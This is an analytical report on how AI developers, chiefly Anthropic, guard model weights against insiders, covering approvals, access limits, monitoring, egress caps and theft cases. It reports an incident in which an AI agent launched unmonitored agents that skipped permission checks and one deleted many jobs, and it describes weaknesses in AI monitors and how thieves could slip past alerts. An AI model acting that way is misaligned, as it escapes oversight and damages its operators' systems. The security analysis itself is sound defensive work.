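Machines sometimes fail when nobody is available to approve a repair, so organizations often let one person act alone in an emergency. The Air Force permits this when there is an immediate threat to people's safety or to the security of a weapon, and it specifies that war exercises do not count. An earlier wording of the NIST control, which appears in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, waives the second approval when "immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety". Under the newer wording, organizations are only asked to consider the risk of requiring a second approval at such times. A crashed server would rarely meet the Air Force's test or the earlier NIST one, though a developer losing customers might be tempted to treat it as an emergency.

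Anthropic does not describe an emergency route to the weights in either report, and it may not have one. But its controls had exceptions of some kind in May 2025, since it was still working to reduce them. Any developer that claims nobody can reach the weights alone has to account for such exceptions. If ten engineers on call can skip the approval, the claim is false for those ten, however carefully their colleagues check ordinary requests. The developer could still claim that every emergency use triggers an alert and a later review, but that claim is about detecting theft after access has begun.

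### Relying on people outside the claim

In 2023 Anthropic recommended two-party authorization partly as a defense against insiders. Since May 2025 it has used the same control to support a claim to protect model weights, but that claim excludes the insiders who need a second person's approval.

As in the example of Ana and Ben, the approval requirement still protects against attackers who remain in scope, such as a gang that hijacks an engineer's account. Anthropic can rely on the approver here without contradicting itself, because it can believe that nearly all its engineers are honest and still not claim that it could stop a dishonest one.

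The argument should state its reliance on the approver as a premise and give evidence for it. The approver is probably an engineer who can request access himself, so the claim doesn't cover him either. Anthropic has published nothing that shows how often approvers would notice something wrong with a request that seems to come from a colleague.

Anthropic could use the control it already has to promise that none of the excluded engineers can get access without a colleague's agreement. This would be much weaker than promising that they could not steal the weights, but outside auditors could test it by checking whether any account, code change or emergency procedure lets one person get access alone.

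## Reducing the number of people who can reach weights

A second person's approval does little to stop a dishonest engineer who has a legitimate task, so a developer can also let fewer people request access and limit what those people receive. Security engineers call this access minimization.

### People, permissions and time

A developer can limit how many people have access to model weights, what each of them can do, and how long the access lasts. The usual guide is the principle of least privilege, under which people get only the access their work needs, and only while they need it.

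Suppose a developer has 40 engineers with permanent permission to read and copy the weights, and each needs it for only four hours a week. Limiting access to those hours cuts the weekly total from 6,720 account-hours (40 × 168) to 160 (40 × 4). A hacker who takes over one engineer's account at a random moment then has about a 2 percent chance of immediate access to the weights. The change does almost nothing to stop a dishonest engineer, who can wait for her own four hours.

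The company then notices that 30 of the engineers only run tests on the model, so it gives them a tool that returns test results without letting them open the files. If the tool is sound, only ten people can still copy the weights. This second change protects against dishonest engineers as well as hackers, so it matters which of the three quantities a developer has reduced.

### Anthropic's plans of October 2024

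Anthropic planned to reduce all three. It would replace standing access with temporary access that came with only "the smallest set of necessary permissions". It also planned to give researchers tools that work "without direct access to model weights". The tools are probably the most important of these plans for preventing insider theft, since they would reduce the number of people who can copy weights and still let researchers do their jobs.

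Anthropic also planned clearance levels and compartments. A clearance level limits the sensitivity of the material a person may see. Compartments divide material of similar sensitivity according to who needs it, so a chip specialist and a training specialist with the same clearance might be unable to open each other's files. Anthropic planned to divide its compartments by type of asset, and expected them to limit the damage from a break-in and reduce insider risk.

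Compartments can keep a researcher away from the weights of models she doesn't work on, but not from those of the model she does. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* makes compartments the central principle for protecting a different asset, the research ideas behind a model, which can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND notes that weights are easier to guard in one respect, because a developer can keep them on a few secured servers.

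Anthropic wrote in 2024 that many of the measures on its list were already in place, but it did not say which. The research tools and clearance levels are not among the ten "notable" controls it published in February 2026. Those ten are a selection, so the company may well have both.

### Stolen credentials and honest ones

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a purpose for each of the ten controls. Four restrict sessions, devices, storage and networks. These four affect an outsider with stolen credentials very differently from an employee using her own.

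| Control | Outsider with stolen credentials | Authorized insider |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Loses access within the hour unless he can repeat the login | Logs in again |
| Only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights | Must take over a company device too | Has one already, but can't use a private computer |
| Cloud rules block the copying of weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Can't copy them to his own cloud storage | Can't either, unless she can change the rule |
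| Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks | Can't use the credentials from his own machines | Works from an approved network |

Only the storage rule does much to obstruct an insider. Anthropic's own explanations fit this reading. The hourly login limits a thief's time "if credentials are stolen", and the network rule is meant to make stolen credentials useless on an attacker's own machines. As a side benefit, the device and network rules force a dishonest engineer to act on equipment the company controls and can watch.

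If a cloud administrator could add an exception to the storage rule without anyone's approval, they could also copy the weights out on their own. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its security code, so adding an exception may again require a colleague's approval.

Network segmentation, another control on the list, isolates systems of different sensitivity from each other. It should work best against basic insiders such as the recruiter in the earlier example, who starts on a less sensitive system and would have to break into the one that holds the weights. Anthropic's claim covers basic insiders, so this control supports the claim directly.

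Anthropic's next Risk Report listed the same ten controls in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the storage rule, for example, has exceptions.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a company-wide push, begun in early April, that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. One reported result was that fewer human and automated accounts had standing access to systems that "contain model weights or customer data".

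The mention of automated accounts is welcome. A program that moves weights between servers may need access at all hours, and anyone who controls the program can use that access. A count of people with personal permission would miss anyone who has access only through the program. The word "contain" also covers servers that only store weights, which the policy's "process" may not. But the announcement concerns only standing access, and Anthropic's claim also excludes anyone who can request temporary access.

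### The chance of at least one attempt

Suppose that n people have access and that each has the same probability p of trying to steal the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that none of them tries is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody knows p. The table uses an invented value of 0.0005, or one person in 2,000 each year.

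| People with access | Chance of at least one attempt in a year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0% |
| 75 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 13.9% |
| 2,000 | 63.2% |

The rows for 75 and 2,000 people roughly match the narrow and broad guesses in the LessWrong dispute about who counts as an insider. With this p, the risk is about seventeen times higher under the broad guess than under the narrow one.

Other controls will stop some of these attempts. If they stop four in five, the yearly chance of a successful theft is about 0.7 percent when 75 people can reach the weights and 18 percent when 2,000 can.

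The formula is useful even without a good value for p. When n × p is small, the risk is close to n × p, so halving the number of people roughly halves the risk. For very large groups, halving the number reduces the risk by a smaller proportion. Going from 2,000 people to 1,000, for example, lowers it only from 63 to 39 percent.

A much more pessimistic version of this calculation appears in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an August 2024 interview with the researcher who led RAND's report on securing weights. Nevo argued that no head of a leading AI company has 50 employees whom they could trust with even 98 percent confidence not to steal something worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if they did, the chance that at least one of the 50 would leak the weights is 1 − 0.98^50, or almost two-thirds. With p = 0.0005 instead of 0.02, the chance is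 2.5 percent.

Nevo's 2 percent describes how well an executive can know the staff, and it isn't a yearly rate. If it were, a company with 300 such people could expect six attempts every year, which is hard to believe. The two results differ only because they use different values of p, and neither value is based on data about thefts.

Insiders may not decide to steal independently of one another. They share an employer, and bitter layoffs or a scandal could push many of them toward theft at once. Suppose p, each person's chance of attempting theft in a year, is 0.0001 in nine years out of ten and 0.0041 in the tenth, which still averages 0.0005. Compared with a constant p, the chance of at least one attempt in a year falls from 3.7 to 3.3 percent for 75 people and from 63 to 26 percent for 2,000, because the attempts are concentrated in the bad years. That concentration weakens two-party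 authorization, because two willing people who find each other can approve each other's requests. Among 75 people, the chance that two or more are willing to steal in the same year rises from 0.07 to 0.39 percent.

If background checks halve p, each person's chance of making an attempt, they reduce the risk about as much as halving the number of people with access. But p varies from person to person. Suppose 70 of the 75 people with access have a p of 0.0002 and the other five, whom the company checked poorly, have a p of 0.01. The chance of an attempt is then about 6.2 percent, and removing those five lowers it to 1.4 percent. However, a company rarely knows which people pose the higher risk.

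**Incentives.** Vetting also looks at a person's past, and p can change afterwards. Nevo described how recruiters build a story around what an employee already believes, for instance that AI should be open to everyone or that the company hides too much. They may begin with small favors and later threaten to reveal them. Recruiters can choose whom to approach, so a larger group gives them more chances of finding someone suitable. Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes other ways of getting a model's abilities, such as collecting its answers in bulk to train a copy, according to the August 2026 blog post.

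### Why research keeps the number up

Nevo accepted that AI companies do in some sense need hundreds of people to have access, including model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers. Training repeatedly saves and reloads copies of the weights, and somebody has to look inside a run when it goes wrong. Inference engineers, who make finished models run faster and more cheaply, rearrange the weights to suit particular chips. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal values directly to try to work out how it produces its answers. Each new data center also needs its own copy of the weights and people to look after it.

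A restricted internal interface lets people work with a model without being able to copy it. RAND (2024) describes three kinds:

- Staff can run only functions that the security team has reviewed. The simplest takes text and returns the model's answer. For further training, one function could pass data forward through the model and another could pass the error signals back.
- Staff can run any code they like on a secured server, but the server limits how much can come out, for example to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights in a year.
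- Staff can work freely in a room whose computers have no outside connection, and can't carry electronic devices in or out.

These would cover much ordinary research. Sending a chart of a statistic about the weights as an image would quickly use up an output limit. Nevo proposes that the server send only the numbers and the researcher's own computer draw the chart.

Reviewed functions are harder to make safe than they look. RAND points out that a function returning a single weight is dangerous, because someone can call it repeatedly until they have them all. An engineer could also extract the weights with a function that scores the model by any error measure the user supplies. Popular software for debugging and interpretability meets none of the three descriptions, since it gives full access to the weights, so a developer that wanted to restrict its researchers would have to rebuild many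 of their tools. Nevo said that some employees of AI companies had complained about the idea of using only predefined code.

Some work can't go through such an interface, including copying the weights to a new data center and maintaining the interface and the machines behind it. The developer therefore trusts a small group of administrators instead of a large group of researchers. That is an improvement, but the administrators have the most power to take the weights.

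Anyone who can query a model can train another model to imitate its answers, even if the interface returns only text. A person inside the company's network could probably collect answers faster than a customer, and with less monitoring. The imitation would usually be weaker than the original, though Nevo warned against relying on that.

### Published numbers

In its benchmark for a system that can probably stop insiders, RAND proposes that no more than 100 people may run their own code under an output limit, 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Nobody has persistent access. If each person's yearly chance of making an attempt is the invented p of 0.0005, the yearly chance of at least one attempt is about 4.9, 2.5 and 1.0 percent for groups of those sizes.

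The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how far to reduce the number of people with access to weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure without a sharp reduction, for example to "the low tens". Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND itself thought better interfaces would ease the conflict between security and productivity.

The only evidence of how many people can reach weights in practice is Nevo's remark that even at the companies taking security most seriously, "still hundreds of people have access to the weights". The remark has some credibility because RAND's team had interviewed 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. But Nevo did not explain where the figure came from or discuss any particular company, and the remark predates Anthropic's October 2024 plans and its work in 2026.

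Anthropic gave no figures when it announced that it had reduced standing access, so the number of accounts could have fallen from, say, 500 to 50 or from 500 to 450. It also gave no headcount in its 2024 plans or with its February 2026 list of controls, and no other developer appears to have published one. Readers therefore can't compute the remaining insider risk, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many people have access and nobody knows how likely any one of them is to compromise the weights.

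Anthropic could partly fix this by publishing a rough range for the number of people who can request access. A thief would learn little from it. Readers still wouldn't know the size of the risk, but they could see whether the excluded group was growing.

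## Monitoring staff and limiting outgoing data

No matter how much a developer restricts access, some engineers still have to work with the weights, and whoever approves their access can't control what they do once they have it. The developer can record what these engineers do and investigate anything suspicious. It can also limit how fast data leaves the machines, which gives investigators time to act.

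### From event to response

Suppose an engineer with approved access starts copying weights to a server outside the company. Her machine records the command, her account and the time, and sends the record to a central store where she can't delete it. Software there checks new records against rules and raises an alert. An analyst investigates and concludes that this is theft. The analyst, or an automatic rule, then cuts the connection and suspends her account.

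Anthropic planned most of this chain in October 2024. It wanted a central platform for its main security logs, with rules that trigger alerts, "playbooks" for investigating those alerts automatically, and a casebook where analysts manage incidents. By May 2025 it had central logging, automated alerts and software that watches the network for intruders. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the systems monitoring its servers and employees' devices were meant to catch outside attackers and "malicious human insiders". So the company is looking for a kind of thief that its weight-protection claim leaves out, though it doesn't promise to catch them.

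Monitoring catches a day's copying only if the logs capture it, the software flags it, and the analyst recognizes it, so one weak step lowers the chance of catching the thief. With made-up probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, and 0.5 for these steps, the chance of catching the thief that day is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, so a developer with good logs could still miss four days of theft out of five. Detection also needs to be fast, because once the copy has left, the log may help to convict the thief but can't recover the weights.

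### Alerts on access to weights

A dishonest engineer leaves almost the same records as an honest one until the copying starts. Both log in with their own security keys from company laptops, have a colleague's approval, and open files they are supposed to open. Neither triggers the rules that best catch outsiders, such as an alert for an unknown device.

Anthropic planned in 2024 to check access to weights by hand as well as automatically. People can do that only if there is little access to check, and Anthropic noted in 2025 that two-party authorization makes the task "more manageable". Temporary access also helps, because in the earlier example of 40 engineers it leaves the security team with 160 account-hours a week to watch instead of 6,720.

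Anomaly detection software learns what is usual for an account and flags departures from it, rather than relying only on fixed rules. This works well when people do much the same thing every day, but AI research is less regular. Engineers work through the night before a release, change projects, and copy whole models to new data centers. If the security team tunes the software to ignore such activity, a thief can wait for a busy night, when copying the weights is less likely to raise an alert. She can also change her habits slowly enough that the software comes to treat the new pattern as normal.

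Honest sessions also vastly outnumber thefts. If each of the 75 people from the earlier calculation has the invented 0.0005 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, the group would average 0.0375 attempts a year. If each person also opens the weights five times a week for 50 weeks a year, and the software flags 1 percent of honest sessions and 80 percent of thefts, analysts would receive about 188 false alarms a year (75 × 5 × 50 × 0.01) and one genuine alert about every 33 years (1 ÷ (0.0375 × 0.8)). They could manage three or four alerts a week, but would find it hard to stay attentive when about 6,250 are false for each real one.

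Anthropic has published figures for a related system that monitors the AI agents its employees use for programming. In February 2026, an AI supervisor was flagging roughly 10,000 items a week. A second AI model removed common false positives, a third summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The supervisor caught between 91 and 100 percent of the staged attacks in four sets of tests. But Anthropic left the second model out of those tests, so the results don't show how many of the attacks would have reached a person. The system looks for misbehaving AI, and a human thief might be easier or harder to spot. A developer that monitored its staff on the same scale would still have to decide how much of the flagged activity its analysts should read.

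### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, is a file or system whose only purpose is to attract intruders. Nobody needs to open one for work, so apart from the occasional backup program or file search, any access is suspicious. In 2024, Anthropic planned to use honeypots, "including fake model weights", for "high precision detection". It reported using honeypots in 2025 but did not say whether any contained fake weights.

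Decoys avoid most of the false alarms that anomaly detection produces, but they are poorly suited to catching the insiders whom Anthropic excludes. An engineer who works with the weights every day knows where the real files are and has no reason to touch a fake. A hacker who has taken over the engineer's account has to search for the real files, and so does a basic insider who has broken in from a less sensitive system.

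A decoy could still catch an authorized engineer who goes looking beyond her own project, perhaps for a stronger model than the one she works on. The developer would have to keep its own staff from knowing that the file is fake. Whoever sets up the storage will know, and that person probably has more access than almost anyone else. The file doesn't have to work, because opening it triggers the alert before a thief can try to run it.

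### How a speed limit helps

Egress is the security term for data leaving a system, and an egress limit caps how fast the data can leave. Weights are very large files, so a low enough cap makes stealing them take weeks instead of hours.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. At 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) per second, copying them takes 16,000 seconds, about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits (10^7 bits) per second, it takes 1.6 million seconds, about 18.5 days. If the security team has a probability d of detecting the transfer on each day it runs, the chance of detecting it within t days is

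1 − (1 − d)^t

With d = 0.2, as in the chain above, the chance is about 4 percent for the fast transfer and 98 percent for the slow one. The first two rows of the table show these results, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Arrangement | Time to copy | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 4% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 98% |
| The same limit, with the weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 4.6 days | 64% |
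| The same limit on each of ten connections, all of which the thief uses | 1.9 days | 34% |
| The same limit, with d = 0.02 | 18.5 days | 31% |

The 98 percent figure depends mainly on the assumptions that the thief can't change the limit and that she sends the weights over the network. The first row would apply to an administrator who raised the limit for one night and said it was for maintenance. Someone who copied the weights to a drive and walked out with it would avoid the limit entirely.

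The other assumptions matter too. Engineers often store weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run, and a thief could do the same to shorten the transfer, with some loss of quality. A limit on each connection is much weaker than a limit on total outgoing data. The last row covers a more basic objection, that d may fall as the transfer slows, because slower transfers attract less attention. The formula also assumes that each day brings a new chance of detection and that the security team stops the transfer as soon as they detect it.

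Low limits on outgoing data are practical because a model's text answers are small. At about four bytes per token (the word fragments that models write in), a connection of 10 megabits per second can carry roughly 300,000 tokens a second. A developer could therefore serve many customers through a connection that would make stealing the weights very slow. Images and research data need more bandwidth, and copying a model to a new data center means sending all of its weights. Such copying needs a faster connection, and an engineer who runs these transfers can hide a theft among them more easily than anyone else.

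Against insiders, a limit on outgoing data has a major advantage over alerts because it slows down everyone who can't change it, without needing to tell honest people from dishonest ones. A developer that wanted its security claims to cover authorized engineers could start with such a limit, provided it could show that no single person controls it.

### Anthropic's limits since May 2025

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it wrote that it had "implemented preliminary egress bandwidth controls" and would continue to improve them. It considered this control more experimental than the others it described. Setting limits on outgoing data had already helped by forcing the company to work out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic expected the main benefit to come "over time", as the limits became low enough that a thief could hardly take the weights before someone noticed, even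 after breaking into much of the company.

In February 2026, Anthropic listed its limits on outgoing data among its notable controls and no longer called them preliminary. It wrote that they made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, a weaker claim than it had hoped to make. It listed the limits again in August, and they may be among the controls whose caveats it redacted.

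On August 31, Anthropic announced a stricter measure. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, so an engineer who wants to send the weights out has to use an approved destination or get a new one added. The company also said it had gotten better at noticing unexpected behavior on individual machines.

The next step would be to disconnect the machines from outside networks entirely, which Anthropic suggested in 2025 might eventually be necessary. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had run some workloads in prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) said it planned to move the systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near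 future", but had not focused on giving the prototypes physical security to match. Physical security matters because an insider who can't send the weights over a network has more reason to try carrying them out.

Anthropic has moved beyond its first limits, but it has not published the speed it allows, whether the cap applies to the total or to each connection, or how many people can change it. Outsiders therefore can't tell which row of the table best describes its systems.

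### An employee outside the logs

All of these calculations assume that the logs cover the person in question. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarizes a case from that report in which Anthropic was not logging an employee's AI use. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent followed outdated instructions and started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and the episode was discovered because of the damage.

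Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. It has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the company's admission that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on such clusters.

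Nobody stole anything, and Anthropic has not said that the cluster held weights. The gap was in the monitoring of AI use, so logs of network traffic or file access might still have revealed a theft. Even so, the case is good evidence that an employee could work on a very sensitive system without the monitoring Anthropic intended. It is also worrying that the agents were discovered through the damage they caused, because copying weights leaves the originals intact. Anthropic learned of the contractors' API key misuse from an outside tip, so its own alerts did not uncover that case either.

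Logs that never cover some employees are worse than logs that sometimes miss copying by anyone. In the chain above, the logs capture each day's copying with probability 0.8, so a slow thief will almost certainly appear in them eventually. If the logs instead always covered 80 percent of employees and never covered the rest, the average chance of detection on any one day would still be 0.2. Over 18.5 days, however, it would reach only about 80 percent, because a fifth of possible thieves would never appear in the logs. A thief who knew she was one of them would have no chance of being caught this way.

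Anthropic's AI monitors check every output of one common type from widely used coding tools, but only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic, according to the August blog post. If the software picks requests at random at that rate, its chance of checking at least one request in a hundred is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18 percent. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in traffic sampled at this rate. The monitoring is also simple to turn off. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking it in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had patched. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its leading models.

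Another failure from the same report shows the value of keeping full records. For nearly a year, a setting that disabled the biological-weapons classifiers for contractors' traffic also stopped Anthropic from logging what they would have flagged. But the company had kept transcripts of the conversations, so it could search them afterwards with a newer model, which it couldn't do for the agent that deleted the jobs. The search found no evidence of concerning misuse.

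Insiders are also better placed than outsiders to find such gaps. Anthropic removes some details of its protections from the public version of its roadmap, partly to keep them from attackers, and gives the full version to every full-time employee. Sharing the full version helps staff hold the company to its goals, but it means a developer shouldn't count on secrecy to stop its own employees.

### What monitoring costs staff

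To close these gaps, a developer has to record more of what its employees do, and the extra records will mostly be about honest people. Commercial software for catching insiders can track much more than access to sensitive files. In a study published by Cracked Labs, Christl describes a system from the security company Forcepoint that uses extensive personal data to profile employees and give them risk scores. Its risk models cover "negative" behaviors and "decreased productivity". A tired or unhappy employee could score badly on both without intending to steal anything.

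Such scores are a poor way to find thieves, for the same reason that most alerts are false. If 5 percent of the 75 people with access get a high score, about four people will be flagged, and in most years none of them will be planning a theft. Managers may still start to treat them differently. Employees who feel like suspects may trust the company less, or move their work to tools it doesn't monitor.

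Privacy can also limit monitoring directly. As of February 2026, a fairly small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of having their AI agents monitored. Some of them handled users' data, which needed protections that the monitor couldn't yet provide. That is a reasonable justification, but every exemption leaves some activity unmonitored. Neither account of the deleted jobs explains why Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use.

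Monitoring may also discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. An employee who suspects that the company is breaking its safety policy might open documents outside her usual work, save copies and contact a lawyer or journalist. Anomaly detection software could flag this as possible preparation for theft. If she thinks the security team will question her, or that her manager will find out, she may decide not to investigate.

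This could harm security as well as the employee. Anthropic's 2024 plans for an insider threat program relied partly on encouraging staff to report risks, and a colleague may notice debts, threats or odd questions that never appear in a log. Staff who fear the people reading the logs are less likely to tell them what they notice. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them. It added reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries. Anthropic's summary doesn't mention who may search monitoring records, or whether a manager can use them to find out who made a report.

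The best argument for monitoring staff is that the kinds of monitoring most useful for protecting weights are also among the least intrusive. A limit on outgoing data requires no information about anyone's private life, and a decoy records only the people who touch it. Logs of access to weights cover a small group doing a specific kind of work, and they can clear an innocent engineer after a theft. Reading everyone's messages for signs of disloyalty is far more intrusive and would produce mostly false alarms. It will become harder to balance security against privacy if Anthropic meets its goal of recording all its critical AI development work and having AI search the records for concerning behavior by insiders. Employees would then need to know who can see the results, how long the company keeps them, and what it has promised not to use them for.

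## Recorded cases of theft and misuse by AI company insiders

Nobody has published data on how often staff at AI companies try to steal weights, so any estimate of the risk has to start from individual cases, of which there are few. One engineer stole thousands of pages of documents from Google, and engineers at two other companies are accused of copying files or planting a recorder. No public case involves an insider taking the weights of a leading closed model (one whose weights are secret) from its developer.

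### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets about Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that he took more than 2,000 pages.

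Ding's job gave him permission to read this material. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account on Google's cloud service between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. The department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024, gave the number as over 500.

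Google already had many of the controls that AI developers now cite. It restricted these secrets to employees whose work involved them, required two-factor logins from approved devices, and logged file transfers. Software and analysts searched the logs for suspicious activity. One rule raised an alert if an employee's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another.

According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office on three days in December 2023, while Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work. Two-party authorization depends on colleagues refusing such favors.

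The first upload Google noticed was one Ding made from China on December 2, 2023, to a second personal account. By December 8, an investigator had questioned him. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all the company's confidential information. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Google found those around December 29, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. It then cut off his network access and searched his past activity. By then, 587 days had passed since the first upload.

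The logs had recorded the earlier uploads, so a search of Ding's history on December 8 would probably have revealed them three weeks sooner. According to the trial evidence, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer during those three weeks, less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26 and therefore after he signed the statement. To reduce this risk, a developer could search a person's full history after a first alert and suspend their access until the search is finished.

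An egress limit would not have stopped Ding. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, 2,000 pages would total 200 megabytes, which would take under three minutes to transfer at 10 megabits per second. The two terabytes of weights in the earlier example would take 18.5 days. Ding also could not have pasted weights into a notes application. His case is therefore good evidence that an authorized engineer can steal documents slowly without anyone noticing, but weaker evidence that he could have done the same with a model.

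### How much Ding's conviction established

The jury also convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage, which requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned those counts for lack of evidence in August 2026 but upheld the trade secret verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding was appealing in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

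Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a government talent program in Shanghai and to his startup's plans to serve Chinese state bodies. His lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026).

A jury and a judge heard the same eleven-day trial and reached opposite conclusions about Ding's connection to a government. Their disagreement matters for security claims that exclude "state-compromised" insiders, as Anthropic's does. The legal question was whom Ding meant to benefit, which is different from whether a government recruited him. But a developer whose weights had just been stolen would have to answer a similar question with far less evidence, and its answer could decide whether the theft counted against its claim.

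In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each trade secret count carried a maximum of ten years. The weights of a leading model could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a buyer, so a developer shouldn't rely on criminal law to deter a thief who expects to sell them.

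### Accusations at xAI and OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving to join OpenAI. The complaint gives only xAI's account, so the theft is not yet confirmed. If it is accurate, the most relevant controls would be limits on copying files to personal devices, along with closer monitoring of employees who are about to leave. Ding, too, downloaded files shortly before he resigned.

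An OpenAI engineer has been charged over a hidden device for recording conversations in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Staff found the device plugged into the back of a television on about September 30, 2026, and the company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the Justice Department's account. Prosecutors say security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. On October 5 he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag left in another room and found his wallet and a similar recorder.

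The FBI arrested the engineer on October 9. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He is presumed innocent, and his defense has asked the public to withhold judgment. Officials said the recorder was meant to capture sensitive discussions of the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

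None of the usual controls on weights would apply to such a recorder, because it never touches the systems that hold them, but locked rooms and physical searches would. Recorded conversations between executives could help someone steal weights later, for instance by revealing which staff have access or which protections are behind schedule. Prosecutors also allege that the engineer used a company productivity tool to look up building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. Every employee may need such information, so a developer can't easily restrict it, but the developer could look for unusual patterns in the searches.

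Staff found the recorder within about two days, while Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. One reason may be that people can find a hidden recorder by chance, while a copied file shows up only in a log.

### The contractors who used Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a flaw in a platform that collects people's ratings of model answers gave contractors at Anthropic an API key. This is the clearest public case of contractors exceeding their access at a leading AI developer. The contractors did not reach model weights or customer data, and their access ran through the vendors' environment instead of Anthropic's main API, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

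Access minimization is the most directly relevant control. A key that worked only with the models each contractor was supposed to rate would have been little use to them. Monitoring could also have raised an alert when someone used the key to send requests to a model that its holder had no reason to use. Neither control stopped the contractors before the outside tip.

This may be the same incident that reached the press in April. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Mythos Preview "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). The timing and the route match, but that does not prove the two accounts describe one event.

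About 50,000 people used Anthropic's feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and outside vendors did all the vetting, according to The Next Web. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have gotten a job with one of the vendors. The platforms' users could send prompts to models but had no route to the weights. But if "access" is read as broadly as possible, Anthropic's 2025 footnote might exclude tens of thousands of them from its claim to protect model weights, which would be absurd.

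The contractors could in principle have used the models' answers to train a model to imitate them. Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as the minimum for such an attack to succeed, and a few people with an automated key could collect that many within weeks. Anthropic has not reported that these contractors tried.

### Weights that leaked after their developers shared them

In the best-known leaks of model weights, the developer had already sent the weights to other people. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them.

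In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of the company's older models, leaked by an employee of an early-access customer.

The approved researchers and the customer's employee did not work for the developer, so they were not insiders in the usual sense. But unlike most insiders, they had complete copies of the weights on machines the developer didn't control. Two-party authorization, egress limits and monitoring at Meta could not protect a copy on a university's server. A developer that shares its weights with partners therefore has to count the partners' staff among the people who could leak them.

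These leaks are also a useful comparison because they became public almost at once. The people responsible wanted others to have the models, or at least made the leaks obvious. Someone who stole weights to sell or use them secretly would try to keep the theft hidden.

### Figures from other industries

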